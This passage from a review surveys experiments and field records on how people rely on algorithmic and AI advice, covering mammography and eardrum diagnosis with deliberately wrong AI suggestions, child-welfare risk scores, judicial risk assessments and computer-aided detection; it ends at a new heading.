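*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) did measure whether people noticed errors, and its result is harder to reconcile with the other findings. In the study, 505 people in the United States rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. In one of these, the writer argued that Nepalese people should go on fearing snakes because the tradition had saved many lives. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels.

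On a five-point scale, people gave the fallacious comments an average of 3.35 when they were labelled as human-written, 2.53 when labelled as AI-written and 2.40 when unlabelled. The label "human with AI assistance" had about the same effect as "human", and the labels made little difference to ratings of comments without a fallacy. Since people did about as well with the AI label as with no label, the human label seems to have made them less careful. They also finished about three minutes sooner when a human was listed as the main author. The difference is surprisingly large for one line of text, so it would be good for another team to repeat the experiment.

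The human label made people worse at spotting bad arguments, while the algorithm label made teachers worse at correcting harsh marks. One possible reason is that people trust machines more at some tasks than others. Computers are good at adding up correct answers, but people may doubt that a machine can argue about snakes. Teachers might also feel comfortable overruling a colleague, whereas the readers of the comments were judging a stranger's argument and had no mark to overrule. Neither experiment tested these explanations, but the results show that telling reviewers a suggestion came from AI doesn't reliably make them more or less careful.

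### Errors that outlast the aid

*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) describes an experiment with an unaided group, which Beck and colleagues and Goulas and colleagues did not have. Participants chose between job candidates with AI-written résumés, and the researchers simulated a biased AI's recommendations. Participants showed little bias on their own but followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time. The influence was large, though choosing a candidate seldom has a single right answer.

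In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants saw squares made up of 2,500 dark and light dots, which stood for cells in a tissue sample. Half of the participants learned that more dark cells than light meant the patient had an invented disease, and the other half learned the opposite rule.

An imaginary AI labelled each sample as positive or negative. It was right on every sample except those with 40% dark cells, which it always labelled positive although they were negative. None of these appeared among the first ten samples, so that people could develop some trust.

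In the first experiment, 169 psychology students classified 60 samples, ten of which had the misleading label. Students who saw the AI's labels got an average of 2.21 of those ten wrong, compared with 0.69 for those who worked alone. The difference is clear evidence that the labels caused errors, because both groups judged the same samples and the rule was simple. It's less clear that most people were affected, because scores in the aided group varied a lot. This suggests that some students followed the AI most of the time while many others hardly did.

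The second and third experiments tested what happens after the AI is removed. In the second, 199 online participants classified 60 samples with or without the AI, and then everyone classified 25 more without it. In the third, 197 people classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without, some starting with the AI and others without it. These are the percentages of samples with 40% dark cells that participants misclassified.

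| Experiment | Order of work | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | With the AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third | With the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third | Alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake after it was removed. In the second experiment, their error rate fell by about half but was still more than three times that of people who had never seen the AI's labels. In the third, their error rate barely fell, even though the instructions stated that the AI was now off.

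People also carried the AI's mistake over to samples it had never labelled. In the unaided phases, Vicente and Matute included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. People who had previously worked with the AI classified more of these in the direction of its error than people who had not, on average 2.91 compared with 2.15 in the second experiment and 3.72 compared with 2.65 in the third.

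Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People may need time to get back into the habit of examining samples themselves, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The second seems more likely, because someone who has repeatedly seen samples with 40% dark cells labelled as positive could conclude that 40% is enough, and would then label a sample with 50% dark cells as positive too. Slow readjustment doesn't so easily explain why judgments of the evenly balanced samples should shift in one direction.

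In the third experiment, practicing without the AI first did not protect people from its wrong suggestions. Participants who had just classified 40 samples on their own, and got 93% of the relevant ones right, then made as many errors with the AI as those who had started with it. Practicing first differs from judging each item before seeing the AI's suggestion for it. Noticing that the AI was unreliable was not enough protection either, as 81% of participants said they had spotted mistakes in its advice.

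The second phase came straight after the first, so the results can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day, though Vicente and Matute describe a long-term influence. The participants were also beginners at an invented task, and a pathologist with years of experience would presumably not adopt a new rule so easily.

Even a short-lived effect would be a problem for projects that check for bias by temporarily hiding the suggestions. Reviewers who have just worked through hundreds of a model's labels may have learned to label the way it does, so the labels they then make alone are not a true unaided baseline. The annotators in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* saw the model's answers first and then labelled the same texts with the answers hidden, which is another reason to draw only weak conclusions from their later labels. People who have never seen the model's output would provide a safer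 baseline.

### How drift grows with repetition

In Vicente and Matute's second and third experiments, people made more errors on the later misleading samples than on the earlier ones while the AI was present. They may have been tired or come to rely more on the AI. Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied this increase more closely in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, using an AI that had learned its bias from people.

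Glickman and Sharot first showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these answers chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups. It exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When faces are hard to tell apart, favoring the more common answer is a good way to predict what people will say. When they trained the classifier on correct labels with the same small bias added, it did not exaggerate the bias.

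Fifty new participants then worked with the classifier. They gave their own answer for each group of faces, saw the classifier's answer and could change theirs. The first answer matters most because participants gave it before seeing the classifier's. Before working with the classifier, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Over 300 groups of faces, the rate for first answers rose from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last. By the end, participants had moved about three quarters of the way from their starting point to the classifier's rate.

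People can't have been copying the answer to the item in front of them, so they must have learned a general tendency. A study that measures only how far people move from their first estimate towards the advice would miss this drift. Someone whose first estimates have already shifted towards the model has less distance left to move, and would appear less influenced than before.

A second task used simpler, hand-written algorithms. People watched moving dots and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. One algorithm always gave the correct percentage, another gave answers about 25 points too high, and a third made random errors of the same average size. Again, people gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's.

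With the biased algorithm, the average estimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. In a follow-up where 50 people worked only with that algorithm, their estimates averaged 5 points too high, and the bias grew from block to block. The algorithm with random errors did not cause a detectable shift. The correct algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5, and in a separate follow-up this improvement also grew with practice.

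People seem to learn a machine's consistent tendencies, whether right or wrong, and to ignore its random errors. Averaging people's judgments therefore helps less, because the errors they learn don't cancel out. This is also a reason to fix the model where possible, since people get better by learning from a good one. Glickman and Sharot point out that it may be rational to learn from an AI that one believes to be superior. But the participants thought the correct algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, when the two had influenced them about equally.

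To test whether the label contributed to the drift, Glickman and Sharot also repeated the face experiment with answers from other people and with false labels. The table shows the share of participants' first answers in the last block that were "more sad", where reported, and how often participants changed an answer when the other party disagreed.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | "More sad" in the last block | Answers changed after disagreement |
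|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | AI | 61% | 33% |
| Classifier | Human | 55% | 17% |
| People | AI | 55% | 32% |
| People | Human | No drift over time | 11% |

People were two to three times as likely to change an answer when they believed that an AI had disagreed with them. The drift was strongest when the answers really came from the classifier and participants knew it, so both the larger bias in its answers and the label seem to have contributed. The AI label increased deference here, as it did for harsh marks in Greece but not for comments on the news. Estimating the average expression of 12 faces in half a second is another task at which people might expect a computer to outperform them, which fits the idea that the label's effect depends on the task.

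## Experiments with doctors and diagnostic aids

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students, online workers or annotators. Doctors train for years to make the judgements that diagnostic software is designed to support, and a biopsy, a pressure test or a cell count can often show whether a diagnosis was correct. If skill and a checkable answer were enough to prevent overreliance, doctors would seldom accept a wrong suggestion.

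### Mammograms and a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, while they could see the category an AI had supposedly chosen. The AI was simulated, and it suggested the correct category for the first ten mammograms and a wrong one for 12 of the other 40.

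| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | Almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes and months of experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. It also reports that inexperienced radiologists typically rated the AI's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two.

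Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow the AI when it wrongly suggested a more suspicious category. Their average score on the study's measure of this bias was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones. In a clinic, this error can lead to unnecessary tests.

A radiologist who copied every AI suggestion would have got 70% of the last 40 mammograms right. Weighting the figures in the table by how often the AI was right gives an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced group, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. Most of these radiologists would probably have done better by copying, because even when the AI was right, they chose a wrong category for about a fifth of the mammograms.

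An AI that is wrong 30% of the time is unusually poor, so the experiment can't show how many errors would get through in practice. The experiment also had no unaided baseline, as Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge, and some of the 12 mammograms may have been difficult.

### Eardrums, with and without the AI

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 259 primary care doctors and medical students in Sweden 21 photographs of children's eardrums. Participants first had 30 seconds to decide, without AI support, whether each eardrum was normal, acutely infected or had fluid behind it without an acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities for the three diagnoses attributed to an AI. The researchers had invented these probabilities and made them wrong for three photographs.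 A panel of three doctors, who also had the results of a pressure test on each ear, determined the correct diagnoses.

Accuracy rose from 64% to 75% overall. It rose from 67% to 83% on the 18 photographs where the AI was right, but fell from 41% to 25% on the three where the AI was wrong.

If Hedman and colleagues had tested people only with the AI, as Dratsch and colleagues did, they would have seen 83% accuracy with right suggestions and 25% with wrong ones. That 58-point gap is almost as large as the one for inexperienced radiologists, but the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by only 16 points. The rest of the gap arose because the three photographs with wrong suggestions were harder and because right suggestions helped on the other 18. The mammogram figures probably exaggerate the harm from wrong suggestions in the same way, though nobody knows by how much. The 16-point figure may be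 too low, however, because participants had just diagnosed the same photographs and some may have stuck to their first answer.

Every participant saw the same three wrong suggestions, so a second opinion from a colleague using the same software would have been less likely to catch these mistakes. Agreement among participants, corrected for chance, rose from 0.39 to 0.60. Their confidence would not have helped identify the mistakes either, because it stayed at 3.2 out of 6 on the three photographs the AI got wrong, while accuracy fell.

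### Tumour cells and time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues used a working model to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, rather than a fictitious AI whose errors the researchers choose. They trained the model on one collection of breast cancer images and tested it on images from three collections, including one of bowel cancer. About half of its estimates were highly accurate and the rest contained substantial errors.

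The 28 pathology experts judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown. When they used the AI, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. Some of this improvement may come from seeing the images a second time.

The results look less favourable when judged by the 25% threshold for DNA testing. In 67 cases, an expert whose first estimate was on the opposite side of the threshold from the AI's moved to the AI's side. This corrected an error in 29 cases and created one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues count these 38, or 7% of aided judgements, as automation bias. Average error could still fall because most changes did not cross the threshold, but the changes that crossed it matter most to a laboratory deciding whether a sample has enough tumour cells to test.

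There were 19 of these overturned judgements both with and without time pressure, but the experts gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure. Without the countdown, the final estimate put a weight of 0.57 on the expert's own first estimate and 0.41 on the AI's. With the countdown, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure strengthens anchoring.

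But hurried experts had good reason to rely more on the AI, because their own estimates were worse. If 0.41 was the right weight without the countdown, and the experts' errors were unrelated to the AI's, then the increase in the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points would justify raising the AI's weight to about 0.47, close to the weight they gave it. The first estimates were also two weeks old, and a hurried estimate is probably a poorer guide to what the same expert would think on a second look. That alone would lower the weight the analysis assigns to the expert's own view.

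Rosbach and colleagues also report that overturned judgements were further from the truth under time pressure, by an average of 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each condition and a wide spread in both, this difference could easily be chance. The experiment therefore shows that hurried experts rely more on an AI, but not that they rely on it too much. A countdown may also be a poor imitation of a busy hospital, where the pressure usually comes from the number of cases, as Rosbach and colleagues note.

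### Written cases and language models

Diagnosing a patient from a written description is more open-ended than rating an image, because the doctor has to think of the possible diagnoses. Access to a good model does not always help with this task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians GPT-4 and others only their usual resources. The two groups scored 76% and 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The physicians with GPT-4 either did not ask it for the help they needed or did not use the help they got.

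In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to make the AI's help easier to use. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the clinician's and comment on the differences. They assigned 27 clinicians to see the AI's analysis before giving their own. Another 43 first answered using conventional resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

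Clinicians who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% after. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%, and the AI alone scored 87%. The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but clinicians who saw the analysis first did about nine points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The extra anchoring one would expect when the AI's analysis comes first did no obvious harm here, since the AI was usually right. The trial included no deliberate errors, so it can't show how the same order would work with a worse model. Even with this model, clinicians who revised their answers lost points on the diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases, while gaining points in 52.

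The AI also seemed to anchor on the clinicians. Everett and colleagues checked in 58 cases whether the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses. It did in 3% of cases when the AI went first and in 48% when the AI had already received the clinician's answers. A clinician who took that agreement as confirmation would partly be counting their own opinion twice.

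Sánchez (2026) concludes in a review of the field, *Augmentation or erosion?*, that AI helps clinicians detect things in images but not with open-ended reasoning. The conclusion about reasoning rests on the trial by Goh and colleagues. Everett and colleagues found gains with the same written cases, which suggests that whether AI helps with reasoning depends on how clinicians use the model.

Also in 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested what happens when an LLM's advice is wrong. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the recommendations for three cases contained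 deliberate errors.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given recommendations that included errors. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14 points for reasoning and 18 points for the leading diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations. If the errors lowered reasoning scores only on the cases that contained them, and only for physicians who consulted the recommendations, the 14-point average difference would mean a loss of 28 points on those cases across the whole group, and about 40 points among the physicians who consulted them.

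However, the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group working without advice. Physicians could have ignored every error and still scored lower, because the other group received useful help on those three cases. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Everett and colleagues found that good advice raised scores by about 7 to 10 points, and a benefit of that size on half of the cases would account for only 3.5 to 5 of the 14 points. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different doctors and cases, but it suggests that the errors did mislead physicians, despite the course and their freedom to ignore the advice.

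### Where experience helps

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides the clearest case of experience protecting doctors from an AI's mistakes. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without an AI. The AI sometimes marked a harmless feature, such as an artery that splits and rejoins, as an aneurysm, which is a dangerous bulge in an artery. On scans with these false alarms, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating 63% of the time without the AI and 23% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%. Very experienced readers gave the lowest rating 63% of the time either way.

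Each group made only 30 ratings under each condition, so the experiment could have missed a small effect on the very experienced readers. But the pattern makes sense, because the AI pointed to a particular spot and someone who had seen many split arteries could recognise one there.

Such knowledge is less useful when the AI fails to mark something, because the doctor may not look closely enough to apply it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked radiologists' eye movements. The typical radiologist's detection rate for cancers fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. Radiologists also looked at these cases less and for shorter periods, which suggests that the AI affected their search as well as their judgement.

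On other tasks, experienced doctors did better than less experienced ones when the suggestions were wrong, but they were still often misled. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. In the eardrum study, whether experience seems to help depends on how one counts the results.

| Experience | Right without the AI, on photographs where it was wrong | Right with the AI |
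|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% |

The most experienced doctors remained the most accurate, but their accuracy fell by 20 points, slightly more than any other group's. Hedman and colleagues still conclude that the AI misled less experienced doctors more often, based on the ratio of correct first diagnoses that doctors abandoned to those they kept. This ratio was 0.9 for the most experienced doctors and 1.2 for the least experienced, so they abandoned about 47% and 55% of their correct first diagnoses. The most experienced doctors' accuracy fell more because they had made more correct first diagnoses.

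Experience may also reduce reliance on an AI, whether or not the AI is right. In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, reliance on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience, or 0.18 from under five years of experience to over 15. Only two of the 28 participants had under five years, so the study provides little evidence about beginners. An expert who gives less weight to all of an AI's suggestions avoids some of its errors but also misses some of its corrections.

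In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from an LLM improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not that of specialists. Biased lists greatly reduced the gains. The specialists may have discounted the lists, or they may already have thought of the diagnoses.

In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, neither radiologists' experience nor their accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit from it. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more. That is plausible, since doctors who know how often they are wrong can better judge when to defer to the AI.

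### Ignoring good advice and following bad

Hedman and colleagues counted what participants did for each combination of first diagnosis and suggestion, so their results show both underreliance and overreliance in the same people.

| First diagnosis | AI's suggestion | Number of cases | Final diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 3,132 | 91% |
| Right | Wrong | 322 | 46% |
| Wrong | Right | 1,530 | 51% |
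| Wrong | Wrong | 455 | 10% |

When the AI wrongly contradicted a participant's correct diagnosis, the participant ended up with a wrong one 54% of the time. When it rightly contradicted a wrong diagnosis, participants corrected themselves 51% of the time. They apparently deferred to the AI in about half of their disagreements, whether it was right or wrong.

Some of these changes would have happened anyway. Participants abandoned 9% of their correct diagnoses even when the AI agreed with them, presumably because they were unsure or had lost concentration. The published counts imply 70% accuracy with the AI, whereas the paper reports 75%. The mismatch is in the cases where the AI was right, so the true rate at which participants corrected their own errors may be above 51%. Even if the whole mismatch came from cases that participants had first diagnosed incorrectly, they would still have failed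 to benefit from about a third of the useful corrections.

The AI was right in 83% of disagreements, so participants made more errors by ignoring it than by following it. By the published counts, they missed 746 useful corrections and abandoned 174 correct diagnoses after a wrong suggestion. Someone who always copied the AI would have scored 86%. However, nobody had told participants how accurate it was, so their caution was reasonable.

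The AI in this study tended to be wrong on the cases doctors found harder, which would make it harder for them to choose when to follow it. Without the AI, participants' confidence averaged 4.0 out of 6 on the photographs where the AI would later be right and 3.2 on those where it would be wrong. Doctors who sensibly sought help when unsure would therefore have sought it where this AI was least reliable.

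In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they changed their assessment of a mammogram after seeing an AI's output. They said about equally often that the AI had drawn their attention to a finding they had overlooked and that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI. People don't always know why they changed their minds, but these explanations suggest that the residents sometimes took a useful second look and sometimes deferred to the AI.

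The chest X-ray experiment helps explain more precisely why doctors can underuse an AI and still be misled by it. Radiologists' assessments were 18% closer to the AI's when they could see its predictions. Seeing the predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain, so their average accuracy hardly changed. Seeing the patient's history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

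Agarwal and colleagues estimate that radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26 and their own reading a weight of 0.88, where 1 is full weight, but also double-counted what the two had in common. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts the probability at 30%. The AI's prediction is also 30%, based entirely on that shadow. The prediction adds no new information, so the radiologist's estimate should stay at 30%. Treating it as fresh evidence at full weight would raise the estimate to 62%. If the radiologist gave it a weight of 0.26 and, for simplicity, kept their own reading at full weight, the estimate would be 38%, which is still too high.

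This also explains why uncertain predictions do the most harm. A prediction of 30% looks like a warning when only 10% of patients have the condition, even if a radiologist who has already seen the shadow should learn nothing from it. Radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, which counts against another explanation Agarwal and colleagues considered, that radiologists are reluctant to lower their estimates, perhaps for fear of being sued.

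These findings depend on what counts as a correct diagnosis. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of five chest specialists. The main results held under other standards, including one that kept only the cases where the specialists' average was clearly for or against the condition. In another experiment on how people use an AI's recommendations, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people gave the AI too little weight, though they seemed to give it more when they believed it was more accurate.

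Because radiologists underweight the AI's predictions and double-count evidence, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. They would assign many more cases to radiologists with AI if radiologists could learn to combine its predictions correctly with their own assessments.

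## Records of decision aids in everyday use

The doctors in these experiments mostly used an unfamiliar aid for a short time, on cases where their answers would not affect a patient. In everyday work, people may use the same aid for years, make decisions that affect patients, defendants or children, and have to answer for their mistakes. They might check the aid more carefully as a result, or they might check it less because they have got used to it being right or because following it protects them from blame.

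Records of everyday work show how people use decision aids on the job, but they are harder to interpret than experiments. Employers rarely assign aids at random, so people with and without one may differ in skill or see different cases. Researchers also often cannot find out the right answer. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

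### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing them, for most calls, a risk score from 1 to 20 that software calculated from government records about the people involved. The score reflected how likely a child was to be placed outside the home or reported again. If the score for placement was 18 or more, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

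The county later found that some scores were wrong. Database queries had returned zeros instead of the real values, so the software could treat a family with a long history as if it had none. Some information also changed as cases developed, such as who the suspected perpetrator was. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on 11,802 calls to recalculate the scores and compare workers' decisions with both the scores they had seen and the scores they should have seen.

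The workers paid attention to the scores. After the software arrived, they investigated 71% of the cases that would have been mandatory under the correct score, up from 58% before, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. But they did not follow the scores blindly. They investigated 66% of all the cases the software showed as mandatory, and 57% of those it showed as mandatory by mistake. When workers saw a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases in which it was too low and about 30% of the others. These decisions seem to have been good. After investigating, social workers offered services in more than half of the cases whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

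The evidence is better for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. Workers treated cases with inflated scores much like cases with correct ones, except at the top of the scale, where they still investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged cases. Some of those investigations may have been sensible, because most errors were small and a case wrongly shown as mandatory could have had a correct score of 17.

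Workers may also have avoided the errors without noticing them. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family's history in the county's database, which still held the right information. Someone who formed an opinion from these sources and gave the score only some weight would make decisions that matched the correct score better than the faulty one. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to this other information and the workers' experience of doing the job before the score existed were major reasons for the result. They wonder whether people hired later would do as well. An annotator is usually in a weaker position than these workers because the annotator and the model work from the same passage.

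Workers investigated cases that should have been mandatory at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. This result looks suspiciously good, because investigations of such cases rose sharply when the software arrived, which is hard to explain if the displayed score made no difference. The fault did not affect cases at random, so cases with and without it may have differed in other ways. For example, the false zeros may have lowered scores most for families with long histories, whose cases would have worried workers more than the average mandatory case.

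### Judges and risk scores

Judges know things about a case that a risk score leaves out, and they may have aims besides preventing crime. In the early 2000s, Virginia courts began using risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies and sex offences. Nonviolent offenders who scored below a cutoff were recommended for diversion, an alternative to jail or prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it. The two groups should be almost identical apart from the recommendation, so a sudden difference in their sentences is probably due to it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

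The recommendations clearly influenced judges, but judges diverted fewer than half of the people the score recommended for diversion. Stevenson and Doleac estimated the effect of the whole policy by comparing changes over time for defendants who were eligible for risk assessment with changes for those who weren't. Incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change overall, because longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

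Part of the reason is that judges made exceptions for the young. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so young defendants tend to have high scores, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. After courts began using the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the version of the paper published in 2024, they calculate that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

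A judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old who has a high risk score may still agree that the defendant is likely to reoffend. Counting this as underreliance would be a mistake, because the judge's decision depends on more than the risk that the score estimates. The same problem can arise in labelling, when an annotator rejects a model's label because they interpret the category differently.

The 2019 analysis also found that judges seemed to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges didn't find them useful. Using an aid for a long time therefore doesn't always make people more dependent on it.

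Kentucky's courts provide better evidence on what a recommendation adds to a score. The state has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. In June 2011, judges who already received risk scores also began to receive a recommendation against money bail for defendants who scored below a cutoff. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compares how decisions changed for defendants on either side of that cutoff. Judges became 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to release lower-risk defendants without money bail, an increase of about 50%.

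The scores had not changed, so judges weren't responding to better predictions. Albright's explanation is that a judge who followed the recommendation could share the blame with the legislature that introduced it if a released defendant committed a violent crime. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because they took it as a statement of what the legislature wanted. In either case, an explicit recommendation changed decisions more than one would expect from the information in it. In a labelling project, showing people a chosen label as well as the model's probabilities might have a similar effect.

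Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. In the Virginia courts where the scores had the most influence, judges were also more lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with the same scores.

Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports that the number of people released before trial in Kentucky rose by 13% after the 2011 reform, but that more than half of the increase had disappeared by 2016. The law had changed in the meantime to give judges more freedom to ignore the tools' recommendations, so the decline isn't clear evidence that judges had lost confidence in them.

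Judges can also follow a recommendation that is wrong. Albright describes research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines, in which people sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence and their mistakes affected the sentences judges gave. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that judges in Maryland were more likely to follow mistakenly short recommendations for violent offences and tended to discount mistakenly long ones. This looks like anchoring without automation bias, since people had done the calculations.

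### A randomised trial at bail hearings

In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges at a first hearing choose between releasing a defendant on a signature and requiring cash bail. Unlike the court studies above, an experiment there by Imai and colleagues randomly selected the cases in which the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that comes with a recommendation. The first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that providing the assessment had little overall effect on judges' decisions.

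Random assignment also helps with the problem of unseen outcomes. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, judges release 750 on a signature, and 200 of them are later arrested again. With the score, judges release 730, and 190 are arrested again. Nobody knows which of the people given cash bail would have been arrested again if released on a signature. But because the groups were assigned at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would be arrested again if released that way.

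With the score, judges in this invented example therefore released 10 fewer people who were later arrested. They also released 10 fewer people who were not later arrested, 540 compared with 550, so they required cash bail unnecessarily from 10 more. The score made judges stricter but no more accurate. The calculation assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. It gives the difference in errors between the two groups, but not the total number of errors in either.

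*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) used a randomised trial and found that the tool's recommendations did not make judges' decisions more accurate. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison would provide, but it concerns one tool in one county. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from another randomised trial of the same tool, in Utah. It also notes that defendants in court records may have stayed in jail because of other charges or because immigration authorities wanted to begin deportation proceedings. Counting every such case as a judge overruling the score would exaggerate how often judges did so.

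### Computer-aided mammography

Medical records have an advantage over court records because a missed disease often becomes apparent later. Some studies include only cases where the software was wrong. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites one on electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, that software had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. This harm is substantial, but a study restricted to wrong outputs doesn't measure any benefit from correct ones.

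Computer-aided detection (CAD), an older type of mammography software, marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to consider. US regulators approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, increased payments for its use in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with computer-aided detection (CAD) to 129,807 that they read without it. Cancer registries showed which women were diagnosed within a year. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, and they correctly cleared about 91.5% of healthy women either way. Both differences could have been due to chance. The study found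 no measurable benefit from CAD, on which insurers were spending over $400 million a year.

The study was not randomised, so radiologists who used CAD may have differed from those who didn't. Lehman and colleagues therefore separately analysed 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without it. These radiologists caught 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without it. That comparison rules out differences between people, but not differences between the places where they worked. The gap also amounts to only about 15 cancers, because the 45,990 mammograms this group read without CAD would have included about 230 cancers at the study's overall rate. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result.

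One possible cause is the number of false marks. Lehman and colleagues estimate that, even on the most optimistic view of CAD, radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for every extra cancer found. People who do this all day may come to ignore the marks but still take some reassurance from an image that has none. In an earlier experiment that Lehman and colleagues cite, radiologists were less likely to report certain visible abnormalities when CAD had not marked them, which is consistent with the idea that a lack of marks reassures them.

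### Randomised trials of newer screening AI

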